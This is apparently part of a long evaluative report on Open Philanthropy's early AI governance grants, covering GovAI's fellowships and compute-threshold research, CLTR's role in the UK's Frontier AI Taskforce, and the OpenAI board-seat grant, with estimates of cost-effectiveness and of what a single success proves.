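The 2025 figure is uncertain because Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's director, gives 74 fellows in his introduction to the same report. GovAI (2025) also reported that applications had grown more than a hundredfold in three years, which implies fewer than 97 in about 2021. A programme of the 2025 size would have had to accept more than four in five of those applicants. Publicity would have attracted more applicants, but GovAI probably could not have run a fellowship as large and selective as the 2025 one before ChatGPT, however much money it had.

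GovAI also hosts Research Scholars for a year and sometimes lends them to a government department or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that compares its members' policies. It hosted 14 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. Another 16 people finished a part-time online course on AI policy in 2025.

### What happened to the alumni

GovAI reports that about 60% of former fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after finishing. Most of the others are in graduate school, temporary jobs or other fields, including technical AI safety. In an earlier GovAI survey of alumni, the average respondent thought the fellowship had advanced their career by a year and raised their future impact by 50%. Like the Horizon fellows' accounts, these survey answers are guesses by people with reason to be grateful, so I would give the 60% much more weight.

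Even that figure does not measure how many people GovAI added to the field. The 81 fellows of 2025 will yield about 16 additional specialists if 40% of them would have found such jobs anyway, but only four if 55% would have. GovAI turns away more than 99% of applicants, so the people it chooses would probably have done well elsewhere.

GovAI could measure its fellowship's effect with the same kind of lottery that would test Horizon's, and it would get an answer sooner because its classes are larger. If 60% of the winners and 40% of the losers had jobs in AI governance a year later, about 95 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. GovAI plans to take about 100 fellows in 2026, and at that rate it could fill both groups in two years by awarding half the places by lot. It has just built its first full database of alumni careers, but it would also need to follow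 the people it rejected.

The annual reports list the employers of former fellows but not the fellows' names. Former fellows and scholars went to the British technology department, the EU's AI Office, the US Department of Commerce and the US Senate; to think tanks such as RAND and the Institute for Law and AI; and to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Microsoft. Jobs in government are better evidence that the training succeeded than jobs at think tanks that also depend on Open Philanthropy, because a ministry is an employer outside the network, whereas the same donor may be paying for both the training and the think tank job. A few alumni also stay at GovAI, which gave three former Research Scholars longer contracts in 2025.

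The alumni who can be checked by name mostly come from the early group, before the fellowship grew:

- Jade Leung, who led research there while it was part of FHI, went to OpenAI and then to the UK's AI Security Institute. By November 2025 she was its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI.
- Carrick Flynn, who wrote about export controls at CSET, had been assistant director of the Oxford group.
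- Helen Toner, who now runs CSET, was affiliated with GovAI while she studied Chinese AI in Beijing.
- Markus Anderljung worked on loan at the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the British government, and now directs GovAI's policy work.
- Lennart Heim, who studied computing power at GovAI, moved to RAND.

Remco Zwetsloot, who later founded Horizon, was another early collaborator and wrote with Dafoe on the risks of AI. This is a striking list for a group that cost Open Philanthropy at most about $8 million, but we would expect it to look good. Hardly anybody worked on AI policy in 2018, so when governments wanted specialists five years later, they had to choose from a few dozen people, many of whom GovAI had employed. Some would have entered the field without GovAI, and Dafoe had started before Open Philanthropy paid him. Still, a dozen people at one institute learned from one another and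 had time to write, which few universities would have paid for in 2018. GovAI probably sped up several of these careers and created a few.

### Computing power as a point of control

GovAI's work on computing power is among its best known, and Open Philanthropy's support for it included Open Philanthropy's $50,532 grant for a workshop of chip designers and policy researchers. In 2024 GovAI published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Girish Sastry, Heim and colleagues. They argued that a government that wants to influence AI will find computing power easier to control than data or algorithms, for four reasons, which GovAI summarises:

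- Others can **detect** it, because a large training run needs a building full of chips.
- A seller can **exclude** a buyer from it, whereas nobody can take back an algorithm after its inventor has published it.
- Regulators can **measure** it by counting chips and operations.
- Only a few companies make the best chips and the machines behind them.

These properties let a regulator set a threshold in advance. Suppose a law covers any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second. Reaching the threshold would take 10^11 seconds of chip time, or about 11,600 chips running nonstop for 100 days. Real chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer would need considerably more. A university laboratory could not reach the threshold by accident, and the company renting out the chips would know that a large job was running.

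Governments have used such thresholds widely. President Biden's order of October 2023 required reports from developers whose models took more than 10^26 operations to train. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10^25, which in the example would take about 1,160 chips. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but California used 10^26 in its law on frontier AI later that year. ("Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time.)

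GovAI plausibly played a part in this. *Frontier AI Regulation*, published by Anderljung, Leung and colleagues in July 2023, gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold, and the order used the same number three months later. But the figure is a round number just above the estimated training compute of the largest models then in use, and the White House had other advisers, including RAND. The 2024 paper on computing power came too late to influence the order. The dates are consistent with the view that GovAI's researchers helped make the idea of a threshold familiar to officials, but they are weak evidence that any one paper put a threshold into law.

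The same researchers warned that badly designed controls could invade the privacy of people who rent computers, slow economic growth and concentrate power in whoever manages the chips. More models also cross fixed thresholds over time, and a GovAI project has forecast how many will do so by 2028. Developers now also improve results by using more computing power when a model answers a question, which a count of training operations does not include. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher on GovAI's board, examined that change in 2025. GovAI was pointing out weaknesses in a policy that its own staff had helped to make popular, as Open Philanthropy had hoped researchers who were not campaigning would do.

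### Rules for frontier models

*From Principles to Rules* (2024), by Jonas Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, compares two kinds of requirement that a regulator can place on developers of the models it covers. A principle might require that systems be safe and secure, while a rule might require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities by a set procedure. Inspectors can easily check whether a developer has followed a rule, but a rule written for today's models may be useless for next year's. A principle lasts longer but leaves much of the judgement to the company. The paper recommends choosing a point between the two for each requirement, and moving it as people learn.

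European law works in a similar way. The AI Act gives developers of the largest models broad duties, and a Code of Practice explains how a company can meet them. The paper cannot have inspired this, because it appeared after the EU had adopted the Act. GovAI's influence came through Anderljung, a vice-chair of the group that drafted the Code. Other staff advised the European Commission's research service on which models the Act covers. Garfinkel and a colleague helped write the *International AI Safety Report*, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit. These direct contributions to official documents are stronger evidence of influence than citations, but they do not show what the documents would have contained if others had written them.

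GovAI also worked on the companies' own rules. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leading developers promised to publish safety frameworks, which set out the levels of risk they will not accept and how they will stay below them. GovAI researchers proposed a way to grade the frameworks, commented on some companies' drafts, and held a conference with the UK's AI Security Institute, where about 100 people discussed 51 papers.

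A framework needs thresholds of danger, and in a December 2025 report Luca Righetti tried to calculate one for biological weapons. He assumed that AI would enable an extra 10% of people with science and engineering degrees to make a virus as complex as influenza, and would also help them plan an attack. He estimated that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%, adding an average of 12,000 deaths a year. Those figures imply about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. The 11 experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar middle estimates but were very uncertain. A regulator could dispute each step of the calculation, which makes it more useful than a company's bare assurance that a risk is acceptable.

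### A small circle, close to the companies

GovAI's early support came through a few overlapping organisations. Open Philanthropy let a panel, the Committee for Effective Altruism Support, set the size of the 2020 grant. It sent the 2021 grant through the Centre for Effective Altruism, and GovAI operated under that centre's parent charity, Effective Ventures, until 2024. Ajeya Cotra sat on GovAI's advisory board while working for Open Philanthropy, one of GovAI's main funders. When GovAI made that board formal in 2024, it vetted dozens of candidates and chose Ding, a former GovAI researcher, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had once worked at FHI.

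People with such similar backgrounds may share mistakes. They all expected AI to transform the world, and events have supported that view, but they could still be wrong about the remedies. They did disagree on some things. Leung and Dafoe published warnings about export controls while Khan, at CSET, was recommending the controls. The large number of applications, many from people in the middle of other careers, should also bring in people from outside the circle, if GovAI selects them.

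GovAI's closeness to AI companies worries me more. Dafoe left to join DeepMind, where he is now director of frontier safety and governance, according to 80,000 Hours. He stayed on GovAI's advisory board until 2024. Sastry, the first author of the paper on computing power, worked at OpenAI, and staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. GovAI comments on the companies' safety frameworks, and some of its graduates go on to work for them. A young researcher who hopes to work at Google DeepMind next year has a reason to criticise it gently, even if nobody asks them to.

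I don't think GovAI is a mouthpiece for the industry. In 2025 its researchers criticised company policies that allow weaker safeguards when a competitor has released a dangerous model. Others designed reviews in which outsiders would check whether companies keep their promises. Two of GovAI's five directors, Toner and Tasha McCauley, were on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023. But GovAI's 60% figure counts people who went to companies along with people who went to governments, and a critic who wants stronger regulators would value the two very differently. GovAI could answer much of this objection by publishing how many went to each.

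### Size and funding in 2025 and 2026

GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice the $6.07 million it spent in 2024 and about three times what Open Philanthropy gave it directly before 2023. It moved from Oxford to London in April 2025 and ended the year with 40 full-time staff, up from about 30. Its research team grew from 11 people to 17. For 2026 it planned a Washington office, around 100 fellows and a research team 25% to 50% larger. It also planned places for people with experience in communications, operations or fundraising, whom it thought the field now needed.

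Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is still GovAI's largest donor among those whose gifts are public. Its grant list shows $3.5 million for GovAI in 2024, equal to 58% of GovAI's spending that year. Grants in February and June 2025 totaled $6.2 million, or 52% of 2025 spending, according to Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)*. That total excludes at least one other grant made that May. The shares are approximate because a grant can cover more than one year, but they are well below CSET's 82% to 96%.

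The other donors that GovAI named for 2025 were the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, and many people who gave online. None is an AI company, but Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main donor, led the first investment round in Anthropic. Early in 2025, GovAI said it expected to hire a professional fundraiser that year to rely less on a small number of donors. Its year-end report listed more than ten new operations staff, none of them a fundraiser.

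## CLTR and the UK before the Frontier AI Taskforce

Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung, two of GovAI's best-known early researchers, also helped the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a much smaller British group that advises the government, mainly on risks from AI and biology. Before 2023, CLTR had roughly one twenty-fifth of the money that Open Philanthropy gave CSET, and Open Philanthropy was not among its known donors. In 2023 the government set up a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI, which later became the AI Security Institute. If CLTR did much to bring that about, its funding was among the most cost-effective in the field.

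### Who paid for it

CLTR was previously called Alpenglow, according to EA Forum (2023). It was operating under that name by the first half of 2021, when the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended that Jaan Tallinn grant it $1,013,000 (Longterm Wiki, *Grant*). By June it was using its present name.

CLTR's founders, Angus Mercer and Sophie Dannreuther, had both worked in government. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) describes Mercer as a lawyer who had been head of external affairs at the Department for International Development and a speechwriter and adviser in its minister's office. Dannreuther had worked in seven departments, most recently the Cabinet Office.

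| Donor | Amount | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $2.8 million | three rounds, up to June 2022 |
| EA Infrastructure Fund | $100,000 | May 2021 |
| An unnamed private foundation | over £1 million | by CLTR's 2022 annual report |
| Powoki Foundation | $100,000 | by CLTR's 2022 annual report |

The EA Forum's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* lists these figures, which total about $4.2 million. The Future of Life Institute also recommended a general grant of $769,000, which would bring the total to about $5 million if it falls in the same years. Most of the money came from people already worried about catastrophic risks, but the private foundation mainly backed impact investing and help for poorer countries.

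Open Philanthropy did contribute indirectly. CLTR's first big publication had 11 authors and contributors. Five worked at FHI, which Open Philanthropy also funded, and three at CSER. CLTR could be cheap because universities and other donors had already paid to train the experts it introduced to officials, whereas CSET had to hire its own. The full cost of producing CLTR's advice was therefore higher than the $4.2 million.

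### How it worked

CLTR advised officials privately and looked for weaknesses in their plans. It held workshops for officials, academics and business risk managers, and arranged for experts to work temporarily in government. Its founders knew how a minister's office works, so they could tell academics what officials could use and when.

This way of working leaves few public traces. An official who changes a paragraph after a phone call seldom credits the caller, and a think tank that publicises the call may not be consulted again. Because nobody outside these conversations can check what effect they had, it is easy to underestimate or exaggerate CLTR's influence.

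In June 2021, CLTR made its public case in *Future Proof* (Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther 2021). Toby Ord had recently put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Mercer and Dannreuther gave the report a more practical purpose. The Treasury was about to set departmental budgets, so *Future Proof* listed what ministers could do in the next 12 months and gave costs for many of the items. These costs total about £53 million a year, plus a £3 million prize for better detection of new diseases.

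Two thirds of that, £35 million a year, was for free computing power for researchers working on AI safety and socially useful projects. The other AI proposals were much smaller. Ord and colleagues wanted £600,000 a year for a government team to track AI progress, £1.5 million to bring in technical experts through a scheme modelled on America's TechCongress, and £200,000 to stress-test AI systems for as long as they were in use. They also wanted Britain to promise never to put AI into the systems that command its nuclear weapons.

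The most expensive structural proposal, at £8.3 million a year, copied the "three lines of defence" that companies use to manage risk. Small units in each department would be responsible for particular dangers, a central office under a Chief Risk Officer would check their plans, and an independent institute would audit both. Covid-19 had shown the need for such a system. Before the pandemic, the government had estimated in its public register of risks that a new infectious disease other than influenza might kill up to 100 people, and its influenza plan had not provided for a lockdown.

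The former Conservative minister Oliver Letwin, the former Labour defence secretary Des Browne and the Liberal Democrat MP Wera Hobhouse all endorsed the report. The American network never had such broad political support. The difference was partly due to the report's subject, since few politicians in 2021 wanted to argue against preparing for disasters.

### What reached government documents

Three official documents published before 2023 contain passages close to what CLTR wanted.

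| What *Future Proof* recommended | What the government later published |
|---|---|
| Treat AI that does not share human values as an extreme risk | National AI Strategy, September 2021: the government takes seriously the "long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence" |
| Free computing power for safety research | National AI Strategy: a review of the country's computing needs |
| Prepare for a wide range of dangers from military AI | Defence AI Strategy, June 2022: "considering extreme and even existential risks which may arise" |
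| Keep AI out of nuclear command | Defence AI Strategy: human political control of nuclear weapons, whatever use is made of AI |
| A Chief Risk Officer for the whole government | Resilience Framework, December 2022: a new Head of Resilience |

The first row is the most striking because hardly any government mentioned artificial general intelligence in 2021, let alone the possibility that it might pursue goals people had not intended, and the strategy appeared less than four months after *Future Proof*. But the government had decided to write an AI strategy before CLTR published anything. Mercer said so in the Future of Humanity Institute's press release, adding that ministers had also promised a resilience strategy and a biosecurity review. CLTR was trying to improve documents that officials were already drafting. Many academics and companies were doing the same, including GovAI, whose Anderljung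 had helped with the AI chapter of *Future Proof*. The sentence on artificial general intelligence could have come from any of several people who knew one another, and it committed the government to very little.

The evidence is better for the Ministry of Defence. Whittlestone, Cooke and colleagues write in *The UK Defence AI Strategy* that seven researchers from CLTR, CSER and GovAI commented on parts of the drafts and worked with the ministry on how to reduce the dangers. They list the passage on existential risks among several that "reflect our recommendations". This is stronger evidence than a citation in a finished report, because they had seen the drafts. However, they did not publish the earlier wording, so outsiders cannot tell which sentences the ministry added because of their comments.

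CLTR did not get everything it wanted. Whittlestone and colleagues objected that the ministry kept stressing rapid use of AI while relying on safety rules written for older technology. They asked the ministry to say when it would decide that the risks outweighed the benefits, and to set up a panel on catastrophic risks, which they offered to support. *Future Proof* had asked for no AI in nuclear command systems, but the ministry's promise does not rule it out as long as politicians keep control of the weapons.

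CLTR probably had less effect on the Resilience Framework. In March 2021, the government's review of foreign and defence policy had already promised to build resilience against "low-probability, catastrophic-impact threats", an obvious promise to make during the pandemic. A House of Lords committee was studying the same subject and published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in December 2021. Browne and the astronomer Lord Rees sat on the committee and had both endorsed *Future Proof*, so some of CLTR's ideas may have reached ministers that way. The government was still slow. During a heatwave in 2022, the Institute for Government, a think tank, complained that a promised update had not appeared and that weak central coordination had left departments struggling to prioritise risks.

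When the framework appeared, it set out actions for the government to take by 2025 or 2030 (National Audit Office, 2023). Ministers created a senior post for resilience but did not create the independent institute, the part of CLTR's plan most likely to embarrass them.

### How the taskforce came about

In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Rishi Sunak's government announced a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind such products. In April the government gave it an initial £100 million. From the start, its purpose included both safety and helping Britain build and use these systems itself. Ministers compared it to the Vaccine Taskforce, whose head, an outsider from business, had used a large budget and direct access to the prime minister to buy Covid-19 vaccines quickly.

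The emphasis changed over the next few months. On 24 May Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the statement afterwards mentioned "existential threats". In June he announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety, and the three companies agreed to give the government early access to their models for research.

That month he also appointed Ian Hogarth to chair the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had argued in the Financial Times in April that governments should slow the race to build what he called "God-like AI". Under him the taskforce hired researchers from universities and AI companies to test the most capable models for dangerous abilities. It became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. At the Bletchley Park summit in November the government made it permanent as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 renamed it the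 AI Security Institute.

The institute does three things that *Future Proof* proposed in 2021: it tracks AI progress, brings technical experts into government, and stress-tests AI systems. CLTR suggested £2.3 million a year for these, about one fortieth of the taskforce's first budget. It identified the right gaps but in this case asked for far too little. If the government had spent the £2.3 million, it would have had a small expert team in place when ChatGPT came out, and the taskforce might have started work some months sooner.

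### How much of this was CLTR's doing

CLTR described the need correctly, but that does not mean it caused the government to meet it. ChatGPT was almost certainly necessary for a £100 million budget in April 2023, because the government could have adopted CLTR's cheaper version at any time since 2021 but had not. Sunak's personal interest in AI also mattered. He wanted Britain to lead in the technology, and a taskforce that answered to him could avoid the usual departmental delays.

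Without Hogarth, the taskforce might well have spent much of its money on British-made models. Its early announcements suggested it would, and it turned towards testing for extreme dangers when he arrived. The company leaders gave Sunak a reason to take the subject seriously. They also controlled access to the models, and without that access the government would have had little to test.

GovAI's contribution is easier to see than CLTR's. Two months after GovAI researchers published *Frontier AI Regulation*, the taskforce had "frontier" in its name. But the word was already spreading quickly, and the leading companies had founded a Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. Leung, who had experience at GovAI and had sat on CLTR's board, joined the taskforce that autumn.

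Between 2020 and 2022, CLTR helped to make catastrophic AI risk a normal subject in parts of the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence, and this was its most likely contribution to the taskforce. When the prime minister became interested, some officials had already discussed the subject with experts and knew whom to call. That could have saved weeks or months in a policy change that took about eight months. But nothing in the public record shows that CLTR proposed the taskforce, chose its chair or set its budget. CLTR's 2023 annual report, as summarised by Longterm Wiki, describes contributions to the Bletchley summit, which came after the government had created the taskforce.

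The best guess is that Britain would have had a similar taskforce without CLTR, set up a little later or with officials who knew a little less. Even this modest effect could justify the cost. If CLTR's early funding made the taskforce's £100 million only 5% more useful, the gain would be £5 million, more than the roughly £3.4 million its donors had given by the end of 2022. The 5% is invented, and the calculation values the taskforce at its budget, though its results may be worth much more or nothing at all.

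### Politico's account

In September 2023, a few weeks before Bordelon's article on Washington, Politico published a similar one on Britain. It linked Sunak's new interest in AI's extreme risks to people and organisations connected with effective altruism and Silicon Valley, and reported the fear, also raised in Washington, that present harms would get less attention.

There were conflicts of interest. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, as had Tallinn, whose money paid for most of CLTR's early work. Leung was a policy adviser at OpenAI while she sat on CLTR's board, and *Future Proof* thanks Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, for his help. The government responded that Hogarth had agreed to sell his stakes in companies building foundation models. It had also chosen an advisory board that was not drawn from one movement. The board included the head of the intelligence agency GCHQ, a deputy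 national security adviser and a senior family doctor, as well as AI researchers.

CLTR's recommendations do not seem designed to serve AI companies. The free computing power was meant partly for auditing commercial AI systems and building open alternatives to them, which a company trying to protect its lead would not have welcomed. Ord and colleagues also listed discrimination, mass unemployment and the concentration of power in a few firms among the risks of AI. However, they complained that policymakers already talked a lot about bias and transparency and spent very little on the rest. That was partly a judgement about what officials should think about first, and a critic who thinks bias deserves more of the government's attention can fairly object to it.

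Politico's account gives the network too much credit for alerting Sunak that AI might be dangerous. He met the heads of three AI companies in Downing Street, and hundreds of researchers signed public warnings that spring, so he did not need to hear it from a think tank with a few million dollars. The network had more effect on whom he appointed and what they tested, because few people outside it had the relevant expertise.

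### What the early money bought

By June 2022 CLTR had hired Jess Whittlestone, who had contributed to the AI chapter of *Future Proof*, from CSER, but its programme on biology and on how the government manages risk was still larger than its AI work. Founders Pledge, which recommended CLTR to donors in August 2023, also credits it with influencing that year's Biological Security Strategy. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Long-Term Resilience* reproduces part of the Founders Pledge assessment, which relies on CLTR's own accounts of which recommendations the government had adopted, both for this claim and for the one about defence.

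Open Philanthropy recommended its own grant only in October 2024: £4 million over three years, with an offer to match up to £3 million from other donors. The £4 million alone was more than CLTR's known donors had given in total by the end of 2022. Waiting let Open Philanthropy see what the new group, run by two former officials, had achieved before funding it, while Tallinn took the risk that it would fail. But the grant came almost a year after the Bletchley summit, by which time the government had chosen the institute's leaders and purpose. Tallinn's fund was still supporting CLTR in 2025, with another $527,000.

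## The grants that showed less, and what a few successes can prove

People usually write about CSET, GovAI and CLTR, but other early grants ended badly or had little visible effect. Open Philanthropy made the largest of these in March 2017, when it gave OpenAI $30 million, its biggest grant on AI risk until it funded CSET.

### A seat on OpenAI's board

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, had asked Open Philanthropy for money for safety research. Open Philanthropy (2017) proposed a larger grant of $10 million a year for three years, which OpenAI could spend as it chose, with Karnofsky joining the board. He and one other director would oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week and to press for study of future policy problems and for more research on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Open Philanthropy expected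 most of the benefit to come from this partnership and much less from the money.

It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Because planning more than ten years ahead is very hard, a place inside a leading laboratory seemed more useful than any particular line of research. This is the usual argument for a capacity grant, applied to an organisation that was building the technology.

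Critics objected at once. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI and that the real benefit was an endorsement as a safety venture. But the sum was substantial compared with the $38 million that Musk, a co-founder, put in during OpenAI's early years, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. This strengthens a different objection, that the grant helped OpenAI advance faster and left everybody less time to prepare. The effect on its speed was probably small, because OpenAI already existed and could have looked for other backers sooner.

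Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI, which it disclosed. Two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Karnofsky defended the grant to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He agreed that faster progress leaves less time to prepare, but he thought OpenAI took the risks more seriously than whatever company would have existed in its place. He said much of the point of the grant had been to take part in OpenAI's early decisions. He was a director in 2019, when OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. Board discussions are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether he did anything to keep that control in place.

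### What the seat was worth in November 2023

Karnofsky stepped down in 2021, after his wife co-founded a rival company, Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked under him at Open Philanthropy, succeeded him that September. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as CSET's director of strategy and an expert on AI policy.

In November 2023 Toner and three other directors dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. She told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview reprinted by Kanebridge News as *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, that they had lost trust in him and that safety was not the reason. A month before the dismissal, she had co-written a paper arguing that the launch of ChatGPT had made other companies rush out products. Altman told her she had harmed OpenAI, then tried to persuade other directors to remove her. People familiar with the matter said he gave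 one director a misleading impression of what another thought, which added to existing doubts about his honesty.

The directors had the authority to dismiss Altman but had not prepared for the reaction. Employees threatened to leave, managers sided with him, and an OpenAI lawyer warned Toner that she might be breaching her legal duties if the company collapsed. She and some of the other directors resigned, and Altman came back.

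The board had also been poorly informed. In May 2026 Toner testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, 2026). She had said the same two years earlier (Hetzner, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, 2024). Open Philanthropy had wanted to be close enough to OpenAI to react well to events, but Toner, the director from its own network, knew no more than the public did about the most important one, ChatGPT's launch.

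In 2017 Open Philanthropy listed three questions it would ask when deciding whether to renew the grant. One was whether OpenAI would still be a leading laboratory, and it plainly was. Another was whether the two organisations' leaders still agreed on the important issues, and by 2023 Toner no longer trusted Altman. The last was whether the partnership had changed what OpenAI did, which is unclear from the public evidence.

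Open Philanthropy could have foreseen that it might lose its OpenAI board seat. It thought OpenAI might matter most up to 20 years later, but its grant covered three years and it published no terms for keeping the seat afterwards. Karnofsky's engagement, which it disclosed in 2017, was also a sign that he might one day have a conflict of interest.

### OpenAI's governance up to 2026

OpenAI later proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed it to change the plan, and the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out the conditions on which Delaware accepted a new one. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the company's directors. On safety matters, those directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.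 The nonprofit's safety committee can block a model's release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

These powers are stronger on paper than any Karnofsky had in 2017, but OpenAI's *Our structure* shows that every director of the foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did overrule the chief executive once, in November 2023, and most of the directors responsible lost their seats.

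The OpenAI Foundation held about $167 billion in OpenAI equity and share rights at the end of 2025 and made about $41 million in grants that year (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, Karnofsky's former housemate, to its board and safety committee. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the first year under the new rules, notes that he is only the second of 11 directors who does not also sit on the company's board. His appointment met a deadline that was about six weeks away, and it came during an uproar over OpenAI's safety. Musk's lawsuit might have tested whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, but in May 2026 the jury found that he had sued too late and the judge dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

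Little of this resulted from the grant. The attorneys general had power over OpenAI because its founders had set it up as a nonprofit in 2015, before Open Philanthropy was involved. Christiano had by then led alignment research at OpenAI, founded a research organisation and worked for the US government, which was reason enough to appoint him.

### The 37 grants as a portfolio

The OpenAI grant is one of the 37 on Muehlhauser's 2020 list. He rated 22 of them over 90% for governance, four (including OpenAI's) between 35% and 90%, and 11 below 35%. Six recipients accounted for 21 of the grants: the Future of Humanity Institute, the Future of Life Institute, the think tank CNAS, the Wilson Center, 80,000 Hours and the research group AI Impacts.

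Counting the grants greatly understates how concentrated the money was. The table lists the amounts for seven grants, including the two largest, with Muehlhauser's percentages applied to them.

| Grant | Amount | Share for governance | Money for governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2019 | $55 million | over 90% | $49.5–55 million |
| OpenAI, 2017 | $30 million | 35–90% | $10.5–27 million |
| Future of Humanity Institute, 2018 | $12.25 million | under 35% | up to $4.3 million |
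| Future of Life Institute, 2015 | $1.19 million | under 35% | up to $0.4 million |
| GovAI, 2020 | $0.45 million | over 90% | $0.41–0.45 million |
| Dafoe at Oxford, 2018 | $0.43 million | over 90% | $0.39–0.43 million |
| Dafoe at Yale, 2017 | $0.30 million | over 90% | $0.27–0.30 million |
| **Total** | **$99.6 million** | | **$61–88 million** |

CSET received between 60% and 83% of the governance money in these seven grants. If the other 30 grants averaged $500,000 (an invented figure) and all of that money went to governance, CSET's share would still be between about half and two thirds. CSET's 2021 awards, which came after Muehlhauser made his list, would raise the share again.

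So whether the money was well spent depends mostly on CSET, with OpenAI a distant second. But all 37 grants, most of them small, are evidence of how well Open Philanthropy chose.

### What the smaller grants left behind

The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, received one grant in 2018 and two more in 2020. It ran seminars on AI for congressional staff, officials and some members of Congress. Open Philanthropy's 2020 account lists the seminars among work that Muehlhauser thought had probably improved the odds of a good outcome. This is weak evidence, because his own organisation had funded the project and then renewed it. The seminars did reach the right people at least two years before ChatGPT. To learn whether they mattered, somebody would have to ask the staff who attended what they did differently in 2023.

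CNAS received four grants, two for work by Richard Danzig and two for work by Paul Scharre, a specialist in military technology. The clearest result is Danzig's report on the dangers of racing for superiority, which Open Philanthropy used in its own case for founding CSET, so the influence that can be traced is on the funder. Muehlhauser praised an article that Scharre published in 2019, before either of Scharre's grants. Scharre's good work may have led to the grants, which may have paid for more of it, but the praise covers only the earlier article.

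WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm that the former Pentagon official Michèle Flournoy co-founded, received a grant in 2020. In the same period Open Philanthropy paid for a report by Flournoy and colleagues on high assurance, presumably the WestExec project. Muehlhauser found it a helpful account of how well developers can check modern AI systems and how they could do better. But the report achieves something only if the people who buy or build AI systems change how they test them, and Muehlhauser praised only the analysis.

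We know least about the scholarships, which Open Philanthropy funded in 2020 to bring able people into the field. Their value depends on the recipients' careers, as with the Horizon and GovAI fellowships, but nobody seems to have published a count of where the scholars now work. A student who started a two-year degree that autumn would have finished in 2022, just in time to contribute, but the timing doesn't show whether any of the scholars were useful.

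Muehlhauser's examples of helpful work also give a rough idea of which older grants disappointed. Open Philanthropy made 20 of the 37 grants before 2020, so those recipients had had some time to produce results. Nine of the 20 went to five recipients his examples do not mention: the Future of Life Institute, AI Impacts, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and George Mason University, for work by the economist Robin Hanson. These grants did not necessarily fail, since he offered only examples and some of the grants were mainly for other purposes, but outsiders can say little about what they achieved.

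### How much one success proves

Karnofsky told Patel that his job was to find ten things to do and have nine "fail embarrassingly", because the tenth might make up for the rest. Defenders of the early grants sometimes say that CSET is the tenth. One such success is consistent with hits-based giving, but it is weaker support for Open Philanthropy's judgement than it looks.

Suppose a skilled funder's grants each have a 10% chance of a big success, as in Karnofsky's rule of thumb, and an unskilled funder's grants each have a 2% chance. Both make 37 grants, and each grant succeeds or fails independently.

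| Big successes among 37 grants | Poor funder (2%) | Skilled funder (10%) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 53% | 98% |
| Exactly one | 36% | 8% |
| Exactly two | 13% | 17% |

If we know only that the funder had at least one big success, the evidence favours skill, though by less than two to one. If we check every grant and find exactly one big success, that result is about four times as likely from a poor funder as from a skilled one. So someone who has checked every grant and counts only CSET as a big success should be less impressed than someone who never asked about the other 36. If GovAI also counts, there are two big successes and the evidence is nearly neutral.

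The example is too simple in several ways. CSET had over half of the money, so the example should have given it a better chance of success than a scholarship. Several grants paid for the same people's work, so they were not separate attempts. And whether CSET counts as a success depends on whether the chip controls were good. Even with these corrections, an estimate of skill needs the number of attempts as well as the number of successes, and neither admirers nor critics have counted the successes among the small grants.

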